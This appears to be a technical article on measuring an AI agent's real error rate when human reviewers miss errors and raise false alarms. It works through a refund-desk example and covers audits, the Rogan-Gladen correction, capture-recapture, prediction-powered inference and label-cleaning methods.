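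A team that wants to audit expensive proposals more often could audit half of the approved refunds above $500 and a twentieth of the others, as long as it counts each error among the large refunds as 2 and each error among the others as 20. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends random audits with known probabilities as the default whenever there is money for human labels, because the team controls the sampling and doesn't have to assume anything about how reviewers make mistakes.

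They also warn against checking the interval after every audited item and stopping when it looks decisive. In 200 simulated series of up to 3,000 items, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 54% of the series. A wider interval designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of them. A shop can avoid the problem by setting the audit size beforehand.

### Correcting the rejection rate

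If a team knows its reviewers' catch rate (s) and false-alarm rate (f), it can estimate the error rate from the log without auditing that month's proposals. The formula for the rejection rate, r = f + π(s − f), rearranges to

π = (r − f) / (s − f).

The numerator subtracts the rejections that would occur even if the agent made no errors, and the denominator scales up the rest to account for missed errors. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

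At the refund desk, r is 3.9%. If f is 2%, the estimated error rate is 0.019/0.38 = 5.0% when s is 40%, but 10.6% when s is 20%. It is 16.4% when s is 13.6%, the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. The false-alarm rate matters just as much:

| Catch rate s | f = 1% | f = 2% | f = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 15.3% | 10.6% | 5.3% |
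| 13.6% | 23.0% | 16.4% | 8.5% |

Across the table, the same 39 rejections fit anything from 24 to 230 errors in 1,000.

The correction becomes less stable as s approaches f, because it divides by the difference between them. A mistake of one percentage point in r changes the estimate by 2.6 points if s is 40% and by 33 points if s is 5%. When s equals f, reviewers reject errors and sound work equally often, so their rejections contain no information about the error rate and the formula divides by zero.

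The estimate can also be negative, when r is smaller than the measured f. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge that checked whether recommended films were in a catalogue. In one dataset, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative values with zero. That is sensible for reporting, but a team should also keep the original number, because it may be a sign that the measured false-alarm rate doesn't apply to this log.

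A few test cases can change a corrected estimate substantially, as a medical example shows. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test's false-alarm rate came from another study, where 1 of 32 uninfected people tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%. If that one person had tested negative, the estimate would have been 5.7%.

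### How many test items would the shop need?

To measure s and f, the shop can mix seeded errors and known-good drafts with its reviewers' ordinary work. Suppose it uses m seeded errors and k known-good drafts, and the log contains n proposals. The variance of the estimated error rate is then approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + π²s(1 − s)/m + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/k] / (s − f)².

The three terms in the brackets come from the uncertainty in r, s and f. With 1,000 proposals, 50 seeded errors and 250 known-good drafts, the 95% margin is about 5.7 percentage points, so if the estimate is 5%, the true error rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 11%. The audit achieved a margin of about two points with only 239 judgements.

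Nearly 60% of the variance in this example comes from f and about 10% from s. Most of the agent's drafts are sound, so a small mistake in f affects many more drafts than a similar mistake in s. By Choi and colleagues' formula for dividing test items, the shop should use more than five known-good drafts for every seeded error. A team that seeds only errors would measure s but not f, which contributes more of the variance.

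Choi and colleagues' formula implies that, even with an unlimited log, the refund desk would need about 3.6 times as many test items for the correction as it would need audited refunds for an equally precise direct audit. When they tested the correction on AI models judging each other's answers, it needed fewer human labels than a direct audit for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on one benchmark and for none on another. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also found that the correction did no better than a direct audit for seven AI judges predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. On another benchmark, a judge was accurate enough for the correction to do better than the audit.

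The correction can still be worthwhile because the shop can reuse the measured rates for many months, and preparing a seeded error may take less work than doing an audit. Both advantages depend on s and f staying the same.

### Rates measured on other work

Suppose the shop measures a catch rate of s₀ and a false-alarm rate of f₀, but the reviewers' actual rates on the agent's work are s and f. Ameur and colleagues derive the resulting bias, which in the notation used here is

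[π(s − s₀) + (1 − π)(f − f₀)] / (s₀ − f₀).

In the earlier example, the shop planted only visible errors and measured a catch rate of 67% when the true rate was 40%. This biases its estimate of the error rate by 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.67)/0.65, or −2.1 percentage points, so it reports 2.9% instead of 5%. A larger log would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the bias.

The rates therefore have to come from the same reviewers, doing the same kind of work in the same period. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AI judges that checked the work of web-browsing agents. One judge recognised 84% of the successes among the shortest runs but 18% among the longest. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat that analysis, and length may not be the cause. But if the judge's rates came from short runs, an agent that works in long runs would look much worse than it is. In their own partly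 simulated benchmark with four agents, applying one pair of rates to every agent never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar problem with AI judges that marked two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the equivalent of s − f was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Using one model's rates for both can reverse a comparison, and in the paper's case study it led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

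Teams can measure s and f separately for small and large refunds, or for each agent, and apply the correction within each group. But the groups soon become too small. Ameur and colleagues divided agent runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labelled runs, the groups that had at least five successes and five failures covered only 21% of the work they wanted to evaluate. With 4,800 labelled runs, such groups covered 80%.

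### Why METR divided by 68%

METR used a simpler correction, dividing each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, the acceptance rate for human patches that had already been merged. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

The division follows from the Rogan–Gladen formula if reviewers reject every bad patch, so that s = 1. The error rate is then (r − f)/(1 − f), and the share of sound patches is

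1 − π = (1 − r) / (1 − f),

which is the acceptance rate divided by the acceptance rate for good work. If maintainers actually reject only 90% of bad patches, some of the 34% are bad patches that slipped through, and the share of sound patches is (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10) = 41% instead of 50%. If they reject 80%, it is 29%.

METR presents its figures as percentages of a human baseline, not as estimates of how many patches are sound, so the division isn't a mistake. The assumption is also partly true by construction, because METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's automatic tests as a rejection without asking a maintainer. Maintainers did review a small set of such patches, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem.

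METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty in the baseline. The acceptance rate for good work could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, so the model that had 34% of its work accepted could score from about 43% to 63%. Dividing by the baseline also wouldn't work at the refund desk, where reviewers miss most errors. It would give an error rate of 0.019/0.98 = 1.9%, less than half the true rate.

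### Planting errors and good work

The seeded errors should resemble the agent's own in type and difficulty. Rejected drafts provide examples of errors that reviewers caught, but examples of missed errors have to come from audits of approved drafts. If 20 of the month's 50 errors are in rejected drafts and 30 are in approved drafts, a set of 50 seeds should contain about 20 modelled on caught errors and 30 modelled on missed ones.

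Known-good drafts have the opposite problem if the shop takes them only from approved work, because that leaves out the sound drafts that reviewers wrongly reject. Suppose the 19 sound drafts that reviewers rejected were all unusual in some way, and that reviewers would always reject drafts like them. A test with ordinary approved drafts would then find no false alarms, and the correction would give an error rate of 0.039/0.40 = 9.8% instead of 5%. The shop should instead take a random sample of all the drafts its auditors have judged sound, including those a reviewer rejected.

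Neither kind of test item should reach a customer. Anthropic changed only the prompt text. A refund desk can attach a hidden mark that stops the payment after the reviewer has decided. The test draft needs a believable order and delivery record, or careful reviewers will notice that something is missing. The shop must also remove the test items before it calculates r and keep them out of the agent's training data.

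Seeding more errors produces results sooner but can change the catch rate being measured. Adding 100 seeded errors to 1,000 ordinary drafts would raise the share of errors from 5% to almost 14%, and people usually catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Adding 5 seeded errors and 95 known-good drafts each month would keep the share at 5%, but collecting 50 seeded results would take ten months, and the reviewers or the agent may change in that time. Anthropic avoided the problem by testing each person only once, which only an organisation with many reviewers can do.

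Reviewers may also become more careful once they know that some drafts are tests. If the tests run all the time, this doesn't distort the estimate, because reviewers take the same extra care with the agent's drafts. But if the shop tests its reviewers for one announced week, that week's catch rate will probably be higher than the rate for the rest of the year. Telling reviewers immediately which tests they failed can have the same effect.

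A shop can check for such changes by planting test items on randomly chosen days and comparing how often reviewers reject the agent's own drafts on days with and without test items. With 1,000 drafts in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of about 1.7 percentage points, so the comparison would detect only large changes.

### Errors that two reviewers both missed

The shop can also estimate how many errors reviewers missed by having two people review the same drafts independently. In the previous section's example, two reviewers each rejected 40 of 1,000 drafts, with 16 in common. Assume for now that every rejection was correct. The second reviewer found 16 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, which suggests that she catches 40% of errors. She caught 40 altogether, so the total must be about

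40 × 40 / 16 = 100.

Together the reviewers found 64 different errors, which leaves 36 that both missed.

This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching, marking, releasing and recapturing animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces it to Petersen's work on fish in 1896 and Lincoln's on waterfowl in 1930, and uses it to estimate how many articles people miss when they search the literature. Software teams use it to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a program.

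A standard adjustment for small samples adds one to each count before multiplying and dividing, then subtracts one from the result. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses it to estimate unreported cases of the disease. Here it gives 41 × 41/17 − 1 ≈ 98 errors, with a 95% interval from about 71 to 125.

False alarms can distort the estimate much more than chance does. If 10 of each reviewer's rejections are false alarms that the other doesn't share, each reviewer caught only 30 errors. The overlap is still 16, so the estimate falls to 30 × 30/16 ≈ 56. The shop can avoid this by auditing the 64 drafts that at least one reviewer rejected and removing the false alarms before calculating. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* similarly combined capture–recapture with a check of which recorded whooping cough cases were real.

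The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose there are 100 errors, 60 blatant and 40 subtle, and each reviewer catches 60% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer catches 36 + 4 = 40 errors. The overlap is 60 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 22, so the estimate is 40 × 40/22 ≈ 73, which is 27 too low. Errors that neither reviewer can see don't affect the overlap, so the estimate leaves them out.

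The estimate is too high when one reviewer tends to find the errors the other misses. If one mostly checks the amounts and the other mostly checks the recipients, each might catch 40 errors with only 8 in common, which would give an estimate of 200 errors.

Two reviewers' decisions can't show which way the bias goes. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources of cases, because testing whether two are independent requires a third. It also explains that hospital records and disease registers can overlap because the doctor who codes the diagnosis often reports the case too. Similarly, Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three AI judges' mistakes were clearly related, and two of those judges used the same underlying model. Adding more such judges would provide less evidence than adding the same number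 of independent ones.

### Complaints, reverts and repeat refunds

Some errors become visible after approval, when a customer complains, a shop has to issue a second refund, or a programmer reverts (undoes) the agent's change. These outcomes are useful because they don't depend on what the reviewer noticed, but they arrive late and reveal only some of the errors.

Suppose that 18 of the 30 wrong refunds that reviewers approved were too small and 12 were too large. If 10 of the underpaid customers complain and none of the overpaid ones do, the shop will eventually learn of 10 errors from complaints. If half of those complaints arrive after the end of the month, a report written on the last day will include only 5. The latest month will therefore seem to have fewer errors than earlier ones unless the shop allows the same time for complaints in every month, for example by counting only those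 made within 30 days of each refund.

Someone also has to check the complaints and reverts. A customer may complain about a refund that followed the policy, and a programmer may revert a correct change because the product plans have changed. Programmers may also fix a real bug with a further change instead of a revert.

An audit can show what share of errors lead to complaints. If audits over several months find 30 errors among approved refunds, and 10 of those also led to complaints, the shop could multiply its verified complaints by three to estimate its total errors among approved refunds. This works only while customers stay as likely to complain and the agent keeps making the same kinds of errors. If a new version of the agent overpays customers instead of underpaying them, complaints will almost stop even though the errors continue.

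Even knowing exactly which approved refunds were wrong would give only the share of all proposed refunds that were wrong and approved, which is π(1 − s). If reviewers become more careful and catch 60% of 50 errors instead of 40%, the number that reach customers falls from 30 to 20, even though the agent still makes 50 errors.

Rejected drafts have no such outcomes, because the shop never pays those refunds. The team can still safely check whether some kinds of rejections were right. It can run a rejected code change in an isolated copy of the software, or pay a random tenth of the rejected refunds under $20 and track the outcomes. It can't do this with a command that might delete a customer database, so it still needs an audit for dangerous actions.

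### A small audit and many cheap labels

An AI checker can label every proposal at little cost, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the checker's average mistake with a small random audit. Suppose a checker marks 80 of the 1,000 refund drafts as errors, or 8%. An auditor judges a random 200 of the 1,000 drafts and finds 10 errors, while the checker marked 16 of those 200. The checker's rate is too high by 6/200, or 3 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 8% − 3% = 5%.

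The shop doesn't need to know the checker's catch rate or false-alarm rate to use PPI. But the correction also adds uncertainty, which can make the estimate less precise than one from the audit alone. If 40 of the checker's 80 marks are right and it misses 10 errors, PPI has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the audit of 200 drafts alone.

A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the checker less weight when it is unreliable. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, the best weighting gives the same precision as a simple calculation. The team finds the audited error rate separately for marked and unmarked proposals and then weights each rate by the size of its group. If 8 of the 16 marked drafts in the audit are errors, and 2 of the 184 unmarked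 ones, the estimate is

0.08 × 8/16 + 0.92 × 2/184 = 0.04 + 0.01 = 5%.

The audit of rejected and approved refunds used the same arithmetic, with rejections in place of the checker's marks. The standard error here is about 1.3 points. The shop would otherwise have to audit about 280 drafts, instead of 200, to get it that low.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods using data on which chatbot answers people preferred, with human labels for a tenth of the data. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 points with ordinary PPI, and 76 to 96 points with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

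The savings also depend on having many inexpensive proposals to label. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tested an AI labeller that was right about 82% of the time and checked a random tenth of its work. PPI reduced the number of verified labels needed by about 70%, but it needed 8,943 sessions, compared with 3,045 when every label was correct. That trade is worthwhile when sessions are inexpensive, but not for a shop with 1,000 refunds a month.

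PPI needs an audit from the same period as the log, as Lee and colleagues point out. Suppose the agent improves until only 2% of its drafts are wrong, while the checker's catch and false-alarm rates stay the same. The checker will then mark 5.7% of the drafts. Subtracting the old correction of 3 points gives 2.7%, and applying the old error rates for marked and unmarked drafts gives 3.9%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct 2%, because the only old figures it uses are the checker's catch and false-alarm rates, which have not changed. It would also be wrong if the agent's remaining errors were harder to spot, as they may well be. A small new audit each month protects against changes in both the agent's error rate and the checker's catch rate.

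### Auditors make mistakes too

All of these methods treat somebody's judgement as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements, but auditors can miss errors and raise false alarms, just as reviewers can.

False alarms inflate the estimated error rate more when errors are rare. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of true errors and wrongly objects to 3% of sound drafts. If she judged all 1,000 refunds, she would flag 45 of the 50 errors and about 28 sound drafts, or about 73 in all. Her estimate would be almost 50% too high, even though she is much more careful than the original reviewers.

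The shop can have a second auditor recheck every draft the first one called an error. In the audit at the start of this section, that means 26 drafts, perhaps an hour or two of work. Rechecking only those drafts would remove false alarms but not find missed errors, so the second auditor should also judge some of the drafts the first one accepted. The form should not show earlier decisions, so that the second auditor can't tell which drafts were accepted. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the people checking the AI judge could see its verdict on the form, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls their answers towards it.

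Auditors need all the relevant facts as well as time. If 20 of the 50 errors are refunds for parcels that arrived on time, an auditor who sees only the review screen will accept all 20, no matter how long she looks. The carrier's records would let her identify these errors.

Seeded errors can also test auditors, and the true labels needn't depend on another person's opinion. If the shop changes a correct $60 refund to $600, it knows the new draft is wrong. The auditor's catch and false-alarm rates then go into the same correction. In the example with 73 reported errors, (0.073 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03) gives an estimated error rate of about 5%. This works for wrong amounts and invented order numbers, but not when people disagree about what the policy means.

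A team that can't measure its auditors' mistakes can still estimate how much they might change the result. Edwards and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a range of plausible rates for these mistakes and discarding combinations that give impossible results. Suppose the error rate in the audit is 4.9%, and the shop believes that its auditors catch between 80% and 95% of errors and object to no more than 2% of sound drafts. The true error rate then lies between about 3.1% and 6.1%, without accounting for chance in which drafts were audited.

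## Can better logging and label cleaning reduce the noise?

Some label noise arises because the log leaves out something that the reviewer knew. A reviewer who rejects a refund because the customer has since asked for a replacement parcel knows that the agent did nothing wrong, but a log that contains only the word "rejected" loses this. Four more fields would preserve much of what is missing:

| Field | What it lets an analyst separate | Cost to the reviewer |
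|---|---|---|
| Reason for a rejection or edit | Errors from changed plans and matters of taste | A click and a moment's thought each time |
| Stage | A reviewer's decision from a discarded draft or an automatic closure | None, if the software fills it in |
| Contents of the screen | Errors the reviewer overlooked from errors the screen didn't show | No time, but the company has to store more customer data |
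| Final text | Factual corrections from rewording | None |

A menu of reasons could be short: wrong, unsafe, superseded, changed my mind, style, cannot tell. "Unsafe" is separate from "wrong" because a payment to an unverified account may be dangerous even if no rule forbids it. "Cannot tell" is easy to forget, but without it, a reviewer who doesn't have the carrier's records has to guess whether the parcel was late. If she often chooses it, the shop also learns that the screen lacks something she needs.

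If giving a reason takes five seconds, reviewers would spend about three minutes a month explaining the 39 rejections in the refund example. Explaining all 961 approvals too would take another 80 minutes. But if only rejections need a reason, approving is easier, and reviewers may let doubtful drafts through to avoid giving one.

Suppose the reviewers choose "wrong" for 18 of the 20 errors they reject and for 3 of the 19 sound drafts. The precision of the rejections marked "wrong" is 18/21, or 86%, compared with 51% for all rejections. However, counting only those 21 rejections underestimates the true number of errors, 50, by more than counting all 39 does.

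The codes do help if the shop then corrects the count. For rejections marked "wrong", the catch rate is 36% and the false-alarm rate is 0.3%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction still gives an error rate of 5%. With the 50 seeded errors and 250 known-good drafts used earlier, its margin of error shrinks from about 5.7 percentage points to about 3.6. The shop can measure these rates only if reviewers also give reasons for the test items.

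### Do people give useful reasons?

Hospitals have long experience with reason codes, because prescribing software often asks doctors why they are overriding a drug warning. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh. The menu entry was "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert, for another 43.4%. Doctors typed an explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "CCCC".

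Two pharmacists checked 307 overrides, spread across the types of alert, and judged 79% appropriate, so a missing reason is poor evidence that the person who overrode the alert was careless. Other hospitals record reasons more often. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found no reason for 13% of 6,551 overrides, though only 0.6% had one in the doctor's own words.

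Reasons chosen from a menu can also be unreliable. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) compared prescribers' reasons for overriding warnings with patients' charts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals. They sampled 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often, so their figures may be worse than average. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended". Among 121 appropriate overrides with this reason, the charts showed that only 43 patients got the monitoring, though the prescribers may have intended to do it when they chose the reason. A refund reviewer can give a more accurate reason because she is describing the draft in front of her rather than a plan, but she may still click whichever option is quickest.

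The same prescribers chose "other" 98 times and left the explanation blank in 80 of these cases. Reading the patients' charts turned up a possible reason for 70 of the 80. In 47 cases, the patient had already been prescribed both drugs together, which is close to the menu option "patient has already tolerated combination".

Menu options also limit what an analyst can learn. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied a blood-pressure warning that doctors overrode 742 times. The four named reasons were that the doctor would repeat the measurement, order a different dose, talk to the patient or review the chart. None of them let a doctor say that the recommendation was wrong. Users could express that disagreement only in typed comments, and the 98 they left also included complaints about disrupted work and remarks that another physician should decide. *Why do users override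 alerts?* used a language model to summarise comments of this kind, which saves reading time but doesn't explain overrides that users left without a comment.

Voluntary feedback is less intrusive, but people may stop giving it. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) report in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* that the volume of feedback on a hospital's AI assistant fell when the assistant went from a pilot with 28 physicians to routine use by 1,028 people. A refund desk would probably do best to offer a few specific reasons and an optional comment, and to have an auditor check some of the reasons against the drafts.

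### A teacher that sets labels aside

Teams also have old labels with no recorded reasons. Shahidi and colleagues built AutoRefine to use such labels at Meta, where an AI judge helps decide which of an agent's code changes engineers should see. AutoRefine rewrites the judge's instructions so that its verdicts match whether earlier changes landed (became part of the company's code) or were abandoned.

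A judge fitted to misleading outcomes would reproduce the noise, so a second language model, called the teacher, checks the labels first. It gets the same material as the judge (the title, summary, code and test plan) plus the outcome. If the material explains the outcome, the teacher keeps the label and writes down the explanation. Otherwise it sets the label aside. It can also reverse a label that the material clearly contradicts, but it did this for only 2 of 512 changes.

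The rewriting then takes up to five rounds. In each round, the judge assesses the remaining changes. Where its verdict differs from the label, a language model compares the judge's reasoning with the teacher's explanation. The model then proposes new instructions. Each new reason for failing a change must come with a reason for passing one, so that the judge doesn't drift towards rejecting everything.

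The 512 changes came from an agent that tries to make code run faster. The teacher set aside 60% of the changes abandoned after review, 32% of those abandoned as drafts and 5.5% of those that landed. The gap between the first two figures is a good reason to record the stage at which a change was abandoned. The code usually contained something that could explain why the operating team dropped a draft, but usually nothing that could explain why a change failed after reaching a code reviewer.

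Reviewers' comments offer a partial check. Reviewers gave a reason for 57 of the changes abandoned after review, and in 27 of these (47%) the reason was a problem visible in the change. The teacher kept 19 of the 57, and 13 of those (68%) had been abandoned for a visible problem. Setting labels aside therefore made the remaining rejections less noisy, but it also removed 14 of the 27 changes with a visible problem.

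### Flipping a quarter of the labels

Shahidi and colleagues measured how much noise the teacher removes by taking 185 changes with known outcomes and flipping about a quarter of the labels at random. The teacher reduced the share of wrong labels from 24.9% to 20.4%. Discarding the same number of labels at random from each group would have left that share at 24.9%.

Most of the improvement came from one side:

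| Type of wrong label | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Landed change labelled "abandoned" | 24 | 11 |
| Abandoned change labelled "landed" | 22 | 19 |

The first row corresponds to false alarms in an approval log, and the second to missed errors. The teacher removed over half of the false alarms but kept 19 of the 22 failing changes labeled as passing. It also removed 16 of the 73 changes correctly labeled "abandoned". If it worked equally well at the refund desk, rejection precision would rise from 51% to about 64%, but 26 of the 30 missed errors would still count as good work.

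This asymmetry is partly deliberate. The team wanted a judge that would not block good changes, so it wrote the teacher's instructions to favour keeping passing labels. Another team could change those instructions, but when a bad change looks good, the teacher also has little evidence against a passing label.

Cleaning one kind of label more than the other can make an estimated rate less accurate. In this test, 95 of the 185 changes (51%) had really been abandoned. After the random flips, 97 (52%) were labelled "abandoned", because the two kinds of wrong label nearly cancelled out. The published figures imply that about 68 of the 147 labels left after cleaning (46%) were "abandoned". The cleaned labels are individually more accurate, but using them to estimate how often the agent fails would give too low a figure.

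Noise can also fall without the teacher judging the labels well. On another set of 127 changes, where the code didn't show why a change had failed, noise fell from 25.2% to 14.0%, but the teacher set aside 20 of the 27 genuine failures along with 19 of the 21 false ones. Shahidi and colleagues point out that deleting every failing label would have worked as well.

The judge they recalibrated with cleaned labels improved in a similarly lopsided way. On 43 recent changes, it passed 18 of the 20 that had landed, up from 12 for the old judge, but recognised only 12 of the 23 abandoned ones, up from 11. The researchers had used 26 of the 43 to choose the final instructions. On the other 17, the new judge passed all 8 landed changes, up from 6, and recognised 5 of the 9 abandoned ones, up from 4. It did worse than the old judge on 16 changes from an earlier version of the agent's workflow. These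 are small samples from a single agent, but they suggest that a team would need to repeat the cleaning and calibration as its agent changes.

In a separate experiment, the labels were reliable from the start because hidden tests determined whether each change was correct. The judge could also compare each change with the code that engineers had used. Calibration raised both the share of failing changes the judge caught, from 50% to 64%, and the share of its objections that were right, from 42% to 68%.

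### Facts that are not in the record

Without the engineers' code for comparison, the teacher set aside 12 of 13 failing changes because the code looked correct and only the hidden tests revealed the fault. It set aside none of the 72 passing changes.

The two teams of engineers mentioned earlier rated 56 of these changes from the title, summary and code. They spent about five minutes on each, without knowing the outcome. Of the 25 failures that the teacher had set aside, one team missed 23 and the other 22. Across all the failures, 54% of the engineers' ratings were "correct" and 36% were "undecidable". If the log had allowed only approval or rejection, the engineers would have had to guess on the cases they rated undecidable.

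The engineers did no better on 11 failures that the teacher had kept, and each team missed 10 of them. The teacher had named specific defects in these changes. The researchers could check 5 of its claims mechanically, and 4 held up. However, the teacher had been given the outcomes, and it is easier to find a fault when you know there is one. Some errors are therefore in the record but very hard to see without knowing the outcome.

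Label cleaning can't reliably find errors that leave no trace in the log. Suppose the log contains 100 approved $60 refunds, all with the same complaint of late delivery, the same draft from the agent and the same screen shown to the reviewer, but 2 of the parcels had arrived on time. A cleaning program can't pick out those 2 except by chance, because it has the same information about all 100. If the log also stores order numbers, an analyst can later find the 2 errors by checking the carrier's records.

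The teacher can help locate such gaps. If it can't explain most of a team's rejections, the reviewers may know something that the log doesn't contain. Shahidi and colleagues recommend treating a high share of unexplained labels as a sign that the judge needs better information, and asking reviewers to say why they abandon a change.

### What the theory guarantees

Under certain conditions, a program can learn to recognise errors from noisy labels almost as well as from true ones. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved this in *Learning with Noisy Labels* for class-conditional noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. At the refund desk, that chance would be 60% (1 − s) for every error and 2% (f) for every sound draft. As before, s must be greater than f.

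The method changes how much each label counts during training. A rejected draft counts as

(1 − f)/(s − f) = 2.58 errors and −(1 − s)/(s − f) = −1.58 sound drafts,

and an approved one counts as

−f/(s − f) = −0.053 errors and s/(s − f) = 1.053 sound drafts.

On average, the negative weights cancel the mistakes in the labels. A true error has a 40% chance of rejection and a 60% chance of approval, so its average weight is 0.40 × 2.58 − 0.60 × 0.053 = 1. A sound draft's average weight is zero. Over the month, the weights add up to 39 × 2.579 − 961 × 0.0526 ≈ 50 errors. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to one draft at a time.

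Natarajan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible program trained with these weights approaches the best possible predictions of the true labels as the log grows. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, the method needs more data as s approaches f. The proof assumes s and f are known, so the shop would still have to measure them. It concerns the quality of the predictions and doesn't identify which drafts in the log are mislabeled.

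Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, try to find the wrong labels themselves. Applied to an approval log, their method works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict whether reviewers will reject a draft, always testing it on drafts that it was not trained on.
2. Calculate the average predicted chance of rejection among the rejected drafts, and the average predicted chance of approval among the approved ones. These are the thresholds.
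3. Treat a draft as an error if its chance of rejection reaches the first threshold, and as sound if its chance of approval reaches the second. If it reaches both, choose the more likely label. If it reaches neither, draw no conclusion.
4. Mark the label as wrong wherever this result differs from the reviewer's decision.

In the original example, an ideal model would give each true error a 40% chance of rejection and each sound draft a 2% chance. The thresholds would be about 21% for rejection and 97% for approval. The method would then find all 30 missed errors and all 19 false alarms, without anyone measuring s or f.

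Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every wrong label even when the model's predictions are somewhat off, as long as they stay on the right side of the thresholds. But the model's predictions can differ between errors and sound drafts only if the record contains something that distinguishes the two. The proof therefore doesn't cover errors that leave no trace in the record.

### Why subtle errors break the guarantee

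Both guarantees assume that reviewers catch all errors at the same rate. In the earlier example, they caught 60% of the blatant errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Even if a model predicted these rates perfectly, confident learning would produce this result:

| Drafts | Rejected | Approved | Predicted chance of rejection | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant errors | 18 | 12 | 60% | Error |
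| Subtle errors | 2 | 18 | 10% | None |
| Sound drafts | 19 | 931 | 2% | Sound |

The thresholds are now 29% for rejection and 97.1% for approval, and the subtle errors reach neither. The method correctly identifies the 19 false alarms and the 12 blatant errors that reviewers missed, but none of the 18 subtle ones. It would estimate a total of about 31 errors instead of 50.

The weights from Natarajan and colleagues would still add up to 50 errors, but on average each blatant error would count as 1.5 errors and each subtle one as 0.2. Suppose all 20 subtle errors are in a group of 200 drafts that cite an obscure clause of the refund policy. The true error rate in this group is 10%, twice the average, but a program trained with these weights would estimate it at about 2%. A shop that used the program to decide which drafts to check would neglect this group, even though it most needs checking.

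Experiments with people's labels confirm that the assumption can fail. Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, after flipping labels at random. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) instead had three paid workers label each of the 50,000 training pictures. Individual workers got about 18% of their labels wrong, and their mistakes depended on the picture as well as its category.

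Wei and colleagues then compared training on these labels with training on labels that had random errors at the same flip rates. In the noisiest set, where 40% of the labels were wrong, ordinary training was 9 percentage points less accurate with human errors than with random ones, and a method that corrects for flip rates was 7 points less accurate. The gap was much smaller on a collection with 100 categories, and a few methods did about as well or better with human errors. Sorting pictures is easier than reviewing refunds, because the evidence is usually in the picture. Even with pictures, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised.

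Researchers have proposed dealing with noise that varies by item by adding assumptions or data. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar items have similar chances of a wrong label. This is plausible for refunds, but it doesn't reveal a flaw that reviewers overlook in all similar drafts. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) adds a confidence score to each label. A log could easily include reviewers' confidence, but in the programming experiment described earlier, most participants who missed a hidden defect were confident that their code was right.

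*InstanT* (2023) proves that three noisy labels per item are enough to identify how noisy that item's labels are, if each label is informative. In an approval log, this means a reviewer's chance of rejecting a draft must differ depending on whether the draft is wrong or sound. If that depends on whether a parcel arrived on time, and the screen doesn't show this, the chance of rejection is the same either way, so the proof doesn't apply no matter how many reviewers look at the draft.
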